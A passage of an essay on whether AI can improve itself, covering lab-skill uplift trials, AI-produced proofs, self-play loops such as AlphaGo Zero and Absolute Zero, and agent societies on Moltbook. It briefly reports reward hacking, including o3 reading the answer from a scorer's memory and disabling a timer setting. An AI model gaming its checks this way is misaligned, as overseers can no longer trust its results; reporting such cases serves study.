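Collins later distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge. The length of a wire is merely unstated, and one sentence can convey it once somebody notices that it matters. Balancing on a bicycle is bodily knowledge, and reading about it doesn't help much. Cycling through a city's traffic also requires a feel for how local drivers behave, which people get by living among them and which changes as the community does. A language model can easily fill only the first of these gaps. Of the three examples, traffic most strongly challenges the idea that a machine can copy culture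 once and then work alone.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much practical skill people can get from a language model. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks were like those involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they received no instruction beyond safety training. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

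Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models may still have helped a little. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

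So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected the models to raise completion from about 19% to 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

On computer-based biology problems, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The details of the laboratory trial don't fit very well with one explanation for this difference, that the models had the written knowledge but lacked the tacit kind.

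Of the tasks, growing human cells should have depended most on tacit knowledge, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet group managed it without a mentor, as did 69% of the people with language models. The models helped less with joining pieces of DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences or reagents. Such information is easy to write down, so tacit knowledge can't explain why they helped less with that task.

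Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Videos are also recorded culture, and they can show how to hold a pipette or what dying cells look like. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that text leaves out practical skill than that no recording could convey it. It also tested novices with advice from a model, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. An experienced biologist, or a robot that the model controlled directly, might achieve more with the same system.

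### Research without the recipe

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI systems perform as they get less written guidance. More than 40 experts prepared 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. Each project comes in four versions, which have the same data, goal and scoring but different amounts of guidance. In one project, an agent must predict how a physical system will behave. The fullest version gives the agent the governing equation and every step for solving it, while a sparser one gives only the observations and the goal. The table shows average scores out of 100 for all 18 combinations of model and harness, and for the combination that did best without guidance.

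| What the agent received | All 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal, data and irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 |

The systems score about 22 points lower without the procedure, and only another 2.5 points lower when they also have to choose the method. So their main weakness is turning a method into steps that work. Scientific papers tend to leave out this kind of knowledge, and students pick it up in a laboratory. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current systems are still far from doing research projects on their own.

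Without guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly 11 points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below. But its score with full guidance rose by nine points, so the extra reasoning hardly narrowed the gap between its guided and unguided scores.

The drop may exaggerate how much the systems depend on people. The full procedure includes the experts' choices of parameters, so an agent without it could make different but reasonable choices, reach a different answer and score lower. Human scientists would presumably do worse without the procedure too. The missing knowledge wasn't strictly tacit, because the experts managed to write it down, but the work was slow. Building and checking the benchmark took over 31,000 hours, or more than 500 per project.

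### Proofs that nobody had written

A system that could only pass on what people had already written couldn't prove a theorem that nobody had proved. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced many such proofs, including solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the first of these on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians hadn't known whether smooth solutions in three dimensions could break down. In OpenAI's proof, a fluid starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a vortex that shrinks and spins faster without limit. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours, using millions of dollars' worth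 of computing. The system also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. In one lemma, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the code can't guarantee that the paper is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the code itself solves the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

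On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the model probably failed on most of them. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

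Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that its Lean code addressed the right problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI hadn't yet released.

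On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. That day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a Navier–Stokes paper in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the Riemann proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet said they had checked that the Lean code stated the real problems correctly. These reports may be compatible, since a computer can check that the code proves a statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches Riemann's hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician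 James Maynard put his confidence in the Riemann proof at 98 or 99%. The Navier–Stokes proof still depended on a numerical certificate that its authors hadn't released.

Some of these proofs may turn out to be wrong, but it would be very surprising if they all did. If even a few are right, language models can add to mathematics as well as transmit it. This is strong evidence against the view that they only reorganise what people already know.

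The models still relied heavily on earlier human work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint he believed that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, it remained unfinished for lack of skilled labour, and the published literature may contain many other half-finished programmes that a machine could complete. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, which remains open, and guesses that a solution is far off.

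People also contributed more directly. Alpöge says he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on problems close to the one OpenAI solved in September, partly using OpenAI's software. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work, but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their sessions had helped improve its models.

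### Two rejected papers

AI researchers often have to decide what would count as a good answer before they can look for one, whereas mathematicians can check a proof. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions of this kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the agents couldn't look up. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

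The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original authors', then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, nearly all the failures recurred.

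Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own way of answering the question, knew that an AI had written the papers. Both models also have successors now. But the logs show that the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and that those reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. So the systems had absorbed much of what people have written about sound research and could use it to criticise a paper, but they didn't use it to write a better one.

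Human researchers usually learn when to abandon an approach from working under someone more experienced. The agents may have failed because they lacked that experience, which papers rarely convey because they leave out dead ends. More training on long projects might correct this, but the trial can't show how much would be needed.

### What a complete library would lack

Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in things like books, mathematics and science. A single model can now take in more of the written record than any person could, which largely answers that part of his case. What it absorbs still has scattered gaps. When people notice one, they can often fill it by making a video or paying experts to write down a procedure, but a model that relies on them to do this is still getting outside help.

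Absorbing text also doesn't give a model feedback from the world. A model trained on everything people had written before November 1895 could have worked out consequences of known physics that everyone had missed, as the recent models did in mathematics. But it couldn't have learned that X-rays exist, because Wilhelm Röntgen hadn't yet seen a screen glow in his darkened laboratory. Similarly, finding out whether a new method of training AI works usually requires running the training, which takes computers as well as ideas.

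## Systems that make their own training environments

A system can get feedback without waiting for the outside world if it practises in an environment a computer can run. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced a few weeks before Chollet published his essay.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

The first AlphaGo studied 30 million moves by expert players before it began to improve by playing against itself, the World Economic Forum (2017) reported. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and made random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, describe a loop that combines a neural network with a search program. It works roughly as follows:

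1. The network takes in a position, gives a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win.
2. The search program uses these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations, and spends most of its effort on the moves that keep turning out well. This usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The system plays both sides of a game in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
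4. A training program adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's choices and the winner more accurately.
5. The improved network guides the next search, which therefore finds better moves again.

Apart from a small technical term, the error that step 4 reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − ∑<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*a*</sub>

Here *v* is the network's forecast of the result and *z* is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move *a*, *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the probability the network gave it, and π<sub>*a*</sub> is the share of the search that went into it. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 30% and 70% of the search then goes into it. Training pushes the 30% towards 70%, so the next search starts from a better estimate.

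Each round made the program only slightly stronger, as KDnuggets' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) points out, but the rounds were very short. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that the program played 4.9 million games in three days. AlphaGo Zero then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had defeated the world number one.

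People still designed the network, the search and the learning rule, and AlphaGo Zero changed none of them. It got better at Go without getting better at designing Go programs. Yudkowsky accepted this and wrote that the recent progress in Go involved nothing he would remotely consider a seed AI.

### From Go to reasoning

In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky nevertheless saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero", a system with general intelligence, couldn't overtake people at reasoning and scientific investigation the way AlphaGo Zero had at Go. He argued that human civilisation had itself learned by a kind of self-play. He ranked learners by generality, putting AlphaGo Zero between Laplace's rule and a human, and saw no sharp break on either side of it.

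Whether this inference works depends on how many other subjects share the features of Go that made the loop possible. The rules of Go are exact, so a computer can work out the consequences of any move. A failed trial wastes only a little electricity. A simple program can also verify the result perfectly by counting the final score.

| Field | Exact rules | Cheap trials | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
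| Mathematics | Yes, in a formal language | Yes | A proof checker |
| Programming | Yes | Usually | Tests, for the cases they cover |
| Laboratory science | Only in part | Rarely | Measurements, often noisy |
| Politics | No | No | None that everyone accepts |

Mathematics is closest to Go, although a proof checker only checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving. In programming, a function that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody thought to test. Laboratory scientists can replace some experiments with simulations, but only where the known laws are accurate enough and the computation is feasible. Otherwise they have to do the experiment, which is usually much slower.

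Politics lacks all three. No country can run the same year twice with different taxes, and people who agree about what a tax did may still disagree about whether the result was good.

Self-play can fall short even in a simple model of politics. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to succeed. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program from scratch, with no human games, on a version in which players can't send messages. Its style of play was incompatible with that of programs based on human games, and the researchers suggested that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman Diplomacy. The rules were exact, the trials were easy to run and the winner was clear, but success depended on what the other players expected, and a self-taught player can learn conventions that no human follows. This is good evidence for the context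 argument in subjects where people are part of the environment, though a program can learn human conventions from records of human play.

Go also supplies a suitable opponent. AlphaGo Zero always played against itself, so its practice got harder as it improved. Mathematics problems don't automatically get harder as the solver improves. A solver learns little from problems it can always solve, and a verifier helps little with problems on which every attempt fails. To teach itself mathematics or programming, a system therefore needs a source of problems at the right level.

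### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write the problems as well as solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Suppose the program reverses a word and adds its length, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". The model can then practise three kinds of task:

- It predicts the output from the program and the input.
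- It finds an input that would make the program produce "tac3".
- It works out the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

Python checks the answer in each case. The system discards any program that crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs when run twice.

The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for having set that problem is

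1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* is 0 or 1

A problem that it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 7/8, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. The rule keeps the difficulty of programming problems roughly matched to the system's ability, as an equal opponent does in Go.

The table shows average scores on human-written programming and mathematics tests. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

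| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7B model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although all the practice was in programming.

The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* refers to the practice problems. All the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, and Llama, which started out poor at mathematics, gained least, so the practice may have drawn partly on abilities from pretraining. People chose the three kinds of task and designed Python, the reward rule and the learning method. They also supplied one example program, which returned its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

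For self-bootstrapping, it matters whether a model that has improved in this way then sets better problems. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tested this on a small scale. Qwen3-4B wrote programs in the language Lua and predicted what each would print. Programs it got wrong at least once in four predictions went into a pool with their correct outputs. In each of three rounds, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, then used that copy to write the next batch of programs. The pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.

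Accuracy on a new exam rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, then 13.8%, then 16.7%. But when the original model wrote all 2,100 programs itself, a copy trained on them in a single round reached 14.6%. About three-quarters of the gain was therefore possible without the improved models, and the remaining 2.1 points were too few to show that the extra rounds had helped. The same loop brought no gain on tasks involving whole software projects. A rising score doesn't by itself show that a system has become better at improving itself, though this was one researcher's test of a very small model and doesn't rule out that better models write better training material.

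### Worlds to practise in

A short program is a rather limited training environment. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write small interactive worlds, such as games and simulated databases, and then take several actions in them and respond to the results. They report that major AI companies have considered spending over $1 billion a year on training environments, so a model that could make its own would be valuable.

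For each world, the model also writes a hint. It then plays the world 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and part of its reward for designing the world is

average score with the hint − average score without it

A big gap between the model's average score with the hint and without it suggests that the world is solvable but still difficult. If the model fails even with the hint, the world may be impossible, and if it succeeds without the hint, there is little left to learn. In one world, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65. The gap is an imperfect measure because a hint that gives too much away also widens it. In another world, the hint revealed nearly the whole method, and the average went from 0 to 1. The rest of the reward goes to worlds that the model wins about half the time.

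Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 50.2 |
| Full system | 58.3 |
| No human documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier worlds | 53.2 |
| No memory and no training in design | 40.5 |
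| Fixed set of worlds written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

The full system gained 8.1 points and finished 5.3 points above the best result from training on a fixed set of worlds prepared in advance by people or models. Scores rose most on reasoning puzzles and by only about one point in competition mathematics. The version with neither memory nor training in designing worlds did worse than the original model, so practising in self-made worlds doesn't always help.

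The human documents in the table were 15,000 mathematical and scientific texts. The model read a fresh sample of them before designing each new set of worlds. By Liu and colleagues' measure, 100 of its worlds were equivalent to 68 distinct ones. Without the documents, the figure was 4, and at one point the model produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

This supports the context argument up to a point, since the loop worked much better with outside documents. But the model had probably seen similar texts in pretraining, so the documents may have helped more by varying the subject than by adding knowledge. In that case a stored library would be enough, and nobody would have to keep writing new documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The model can't write worlds more complex than it can express, and a fixed learning rule written by people still updates the model.

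DeepMind has tried something similar in three-dimensional worlds. Its agent SIMA 2 first learns from human demonstrations of video games, and can then practise in unfamiliar games without further human data (Google DeepMind, 2025). Some of these practice worlds come from Genie, a model that generates interactive scenes.

The *SIMA 2* technical report (2025) explains that open worlds have no built-in score for most tasks an agent might try. DeepMind therefore uses its language model Gemini both to suggest tasks and to judge the results. This lets the loop work in many more settings, but Gemini is a less reliable verifier than Python. If it scores a failure as a success, the agent trains on the wrong score.

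### Blind spots, loopholes and collapse

Even with exact rules and a perfect verifier, self-play can leave large gaps in a system's skill. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned much as AlphaGo Zero did. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it eventually won more than 97% of their games. The program wasn't good at Go in general. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late.

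People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur Go player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. KataGo's developers then trained it on positions involving the trick, but the researchers found new ways to beat it.

KataGo had not learned to handle the trick because it trained by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. Wang and his colleagues found the weakness by training a different kind of opponent, which a self-improving system could also do. But the system would have to search for weaknesses that its ordinary training never reveals, and it would be hard to confirm that it had found them all.

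A system can also satisfy the verifier without doing the task. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

More capable systems find subtler loopholes. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned that instead. It also switched off a setting that METR's timer needed. Developers can close a loophole like this once they know about it, but their change to the verifier is another contribution from outside the system.

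Some methods don't need a verifier. *LongZero* (2026) describes work in which a model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, or for being confident. The risk is that this strengthens whatever answer the model already tends to give, right or wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time, so training towards the majority helps. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 15% of the time, and the same training makes the model worse.

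Without a verifier, a model that trains on its own output can also lose what it had learned. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse* in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. When prompted with a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

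When each model in a chain learns from a sample of the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a text, a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the word can't recover it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

Keeping the real data prevents the collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. For a simple statistical model whose error is *E* after the first round, the error after *n* rounds is

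replacing the data: *nE*

adding to the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)*E*

After 100 rounds, the error is 100*E* if each round's data replaces the earlier data, but only about 1.63*E* if it is added to the earlier data. With accumulated data, the error never exceeds about 1.64*E*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with language models and image models.

Collapse is therefore a weak argument for a ceiling, because nobody has to discard the real data. But the second formula never gives an error below *E*, so in this model the synthetic data adds nothing useful. The gains in *Absolute Zero* were possible because Python supplied correct answers that the model couldn't reliably predict. The repeated mazes in *SPADE* had lost their variety but still had working rules and scores, so this was a different problem from model collapse.

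### Does AI research have a verifier?

A good enough verifier for AI research could allow an intelligence explosion even without a verifier for politics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argued in late November that AI research has such a verifier because, like mathematics, it has many measures that a computer can check. He concludes that narrow progress in AI research would lead to general progress in AI. He expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he thinks current systems are worse than people at almost everything and notes that a system that can solve Millennium Prize problems still can't edit his videos.

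He had previously been more doubtful. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* describes a discussion in which he took the sceptic's side against the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on whether AI research is verifiable enough.

Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that Patel had ignored this step. In her view, most of the work of building a general AI is turning vague ideas into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. She thinks this depends on good data and environments, and that mistakes are hard to fix later.

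Patel's main example of a good measure was how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also suggested measuring how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how fast a system that has read nothing written after 1700 could discover general relativity. He argued that advances in learning methods tend to improve results on many measures at once because they are general. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later turned out to work for other text and for images.

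Patel also answered the point about data. He had paid for a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the improvements came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text. Patel argued that machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other subject, so an AI that could replace them could do it too.

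Some of Patel's measures illustrate Wu's point. A system that knew only what people had written by 1700 would lack most of the observations that led physicists to general relativity or confirmed it, so failing the test might show a lack of evidence rather than intelligence. The video-game test already exists as ARC-AGI-3, where the same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, so someone has to decide which score to improve.

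Predicting unseen text is a much better measure, because people constantly write new text and a model can't have memorised it. But it weights every token equally, including commas, and is a weak test of how well a system decides when to abandon a research project. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at making that decision.

Wu is probably right that defining good measures is a large part of the work, but this limits self-improvement only if people have to keep doing it. If one set of measures stays reliable through many rounds, people need to define it only at the start. But if each new generation of models finds ways to game the measures, people have to repair them every time, unless the models can reliably do so themselves. Neither Patel nor Wu offers evidence on how long measures stay reliable.

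Recent evidence of faster progress doesn't settle this. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's conclusion that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities "on well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had removed much information from the public version of the study, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The result also covers only tasks where someone has already specified what counts as success.

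## Societies of AI agents as a new collective

In most sciences, one person has an idea, another builds a test for it and a rival finds the flaw in the test. Wu argued against Patel that AI research needs this kind of work too. But many AI agents could divide the work among themselves. Evans and colleagues think the next great leap in intelligence will come from such groups.

They argue from history that each earlier leap in intelligence produced a new kind of social unit and didn't require individual brains to improve. Primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups. Language let people build on what others knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though a scribe who kept them didn't understand what they did for the whole economy.

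They argue that the next unit will be a mixed society of eight billion people and hundreds of billions, eventually trillions, of AI agents. One person might direct many agents, and one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same.

The later steps in this history are more convincing than the first. Writing and bureaucracy spread without any change in the brain. But in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Even if larger groups were the cause, primates adapted by evolving larger brains, which improved the individual.

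### One mind or a million copies

Evans and colleagues still expect an intelligence explosion, and write that in a very real sense it has already begun. Chollet also expected AI to join civilisation, but not to change the pace of its progress. A trillion agents would be 125 for every living person, which should speed up progress if adding contributors ever does. Chollet's view of science suggests that it might not. Evans and colleagues don't estimate the speed, so they don't settle this disagreement.

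Yudkowsky would reply that a hundred agents acting coherently have the same effects as one. If a company ran a million copies of one model, all working to build a better model, its competitors and its government would face the same problem whether we called this one mind or a million.

This is a good reply when the agents share an aim and an owner. It doesn't cover the society that Evans and colleagues hope for, in which AI systems with different values audit each other, much as courts and legislatures do. That society is meant not to act coherently. But the nature of intelligence doesn't guarantee that we will get it rather than a coherent one. That depends on who controls the computers and what they train the agents to do. Evans and colleagues worry that people who fear a single mind will make policies against a technology that may never exist, but a million copies acting coherently would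 justify much the same policies.

In the context argument, the company's million copies count as one system. The limit premise would therefore be false if the copies could give each other what a human society gives its members.

### Debate inside one model

A single model may already supply some of it. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are trained with rewards for correct answers, and they write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, examined whether these chains resemble a conversation.

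Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base. Another AI model labelled the conversational behaviour in each answer, and its judgements agreed fairly well with a human rater's. On one chemistry problem, R1 objected to its own assumption about which molecule was involved. The ordinary model did not correct itself and got the answer wrong.

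The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the reasoning models behaved in each way, after adjusting for answer length.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +35 | +46 |
| Changing perspective | +21 | +38 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19 | +34 |

R1 also did more of this on harder problems. That alone doesn't show that the debate helps, so Kim and colleagues ran two causal tests. First, they found a feature in a smaller model trained to imitate R1 that was linked to expressions of surprise in conversation. When they strengthened this feature, the model reasoned more accurately.

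In the second test, they trained two small models on tasks such as an arithmetic game, and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Conversational behaviour still became more common. They also first trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues, and the dialogue group improved faster, particularly early on.

These tests make it likely that something in the conversational style helps, but it is less clear that the help is social. Expressing surprise may help only because the model then checks its work, and Kim and colleagues found that part of the effect came through strategies like checking. Checking need not be social, since people can check their own sums without imagining a second person. Evans and colleagues' claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like R1 is too strong, because the causal tests used much smaller models.

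If good reasoning is always a debate, one model can play every part in it, which weakens the argument that self-improving AI is limited by its lack of situated and culturally embedded intelligence. But all the voices come from the same parameters, so a fact the model never learned is missing from every side of the debate.

### The Superminds Test

Separate agents can at least have different information. To find out whether a large population of them becomes more capable than its members, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used a strict criterion. If *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is what agent *i* achieves alone and *g* is what the group achieves, the group shows collective intelligence only if

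*g* > max *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

so it has to beat its best member. If the best of five agents solves 60% of a set of problems alone and the group solves 55%, the group fails, even if the average member solves only 40%.

Li and colleagues ran the test on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million registered accounts. They added agents of their own, disguised as ordinary users, whose posts contained tasks with known answers. There were three levels:

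- **Joint reasoning.** The agents had to solve very hard exam questions through discussion. They did far worse than leading models working alone, and most comments were superficial or irrelevant.
- **Combining information.** The facts needed for an answer were spread over several contributions. Most of these posts got no response, but agents that did respond often combined the facts correctly.
- **Basic interaction.** The agents only had to do something like continue a count. Most posts still got no reply.

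So the agents mostly failed because they didn't take part. A person who posted an exam question on a human social network might also get jokes and silence, and nobody had given Moltbook's agents a reason to help. The result is weak evidence of what a well-organised team could do. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof reportedly came from thousands of agents with a common goal, though we don't know how one agent with the same computing power would have done. Silence isn't a general trait of AI agents either, since METR reported that agents in a July 2026 test coordinated without anyone telling them to.

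The test does refute the idea that a large enough group of agents becomes a collective brain by itself. In Henrich's model, only those who learn from each other count, so two million agents that rarely read each other's posts are closer to isolated individuals than to a collective brain.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Researchers also disagree about how much of Moltbook was the work of autonomous agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society with no human users in the loop. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, is more cautious. People can tell an agent what to post, and the paper's author couldn't verify that all the posts came from agents acting alone.

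*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use timing to separate autonomous posts from those with human involvement. The software behind many of the agents runs them on a schedule, so an autonomous agent should post at regular intervals, and one with a person behind it should post more erratically. An outage provided a partial check, because every agent had to log in again and the regular ones had to wait for their owners to notice. On this classification, the posts that convinced some of the public that AI agents were becoming conscious came from accounts with clear signs of human involvement.

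By contrast, Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, studied the first twelve days and described three agents whose machine signatures, she argues, rule out human control. Three agents are too few to estimate what share of two million were autonomous, but they are enough to show that humans didn't stage all the activity. Lewis also found agents putting old human ideas to new uses. For example, Islamic scholars judge a report about Muhammad by the chain of people who passed it on, and agents proposed similar chains for deciding which software and memories to trust.

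The two findings are compatible, and neither makes Moltbook look much like a society. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that autonomous agents returned each other's comments 23 times less often than people on human networks. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, has the best evidence of something more social. Agents picked up the customs of particular communities, objected when others broke them, and posted more after receiving many upvotes. But they rarely continued a disagreement and usually stopped replying, which is a problem if progress depends on argument.

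Some behavior in agent societies should be easy to change. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict new rules in the agents' instructions changed overnight how much they posted and commented, while mild advice had little effect. But the agents flattered each other, used the same vocabulary and had nearly interchangeable identities regardless of the instructions. The study attributes these traits to the underlying models, so better site instructions wouldn't remove them.

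### What copying gains and sameness costs

Henrich's condition for a skill to grow gives a rough idea of how much this uniformity matters. The number of learners, *N*, must exceed exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577), where *a* is the copying loss and *b* is the spread of the results. Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for AI agents, so the values here are purely illustrative. If both are 1 for a group of AI copies, *N* must exceed exp(0.423), or about 1.5, so two copies are enough. If the copies share most of their errors, and this cuts the useful spread to a third without changing the loss, *a*/*b* rises to 3. *N* must then exceed exp(2.423), or about 11.3, so twelve copies are needed.

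A company that runs thousands of copies would easily meet both thresholds. Sameness among the copies does more harm by slowing progress. The table gives the average gain per generation from Henrich's formula, with *a* = 1 throughout.

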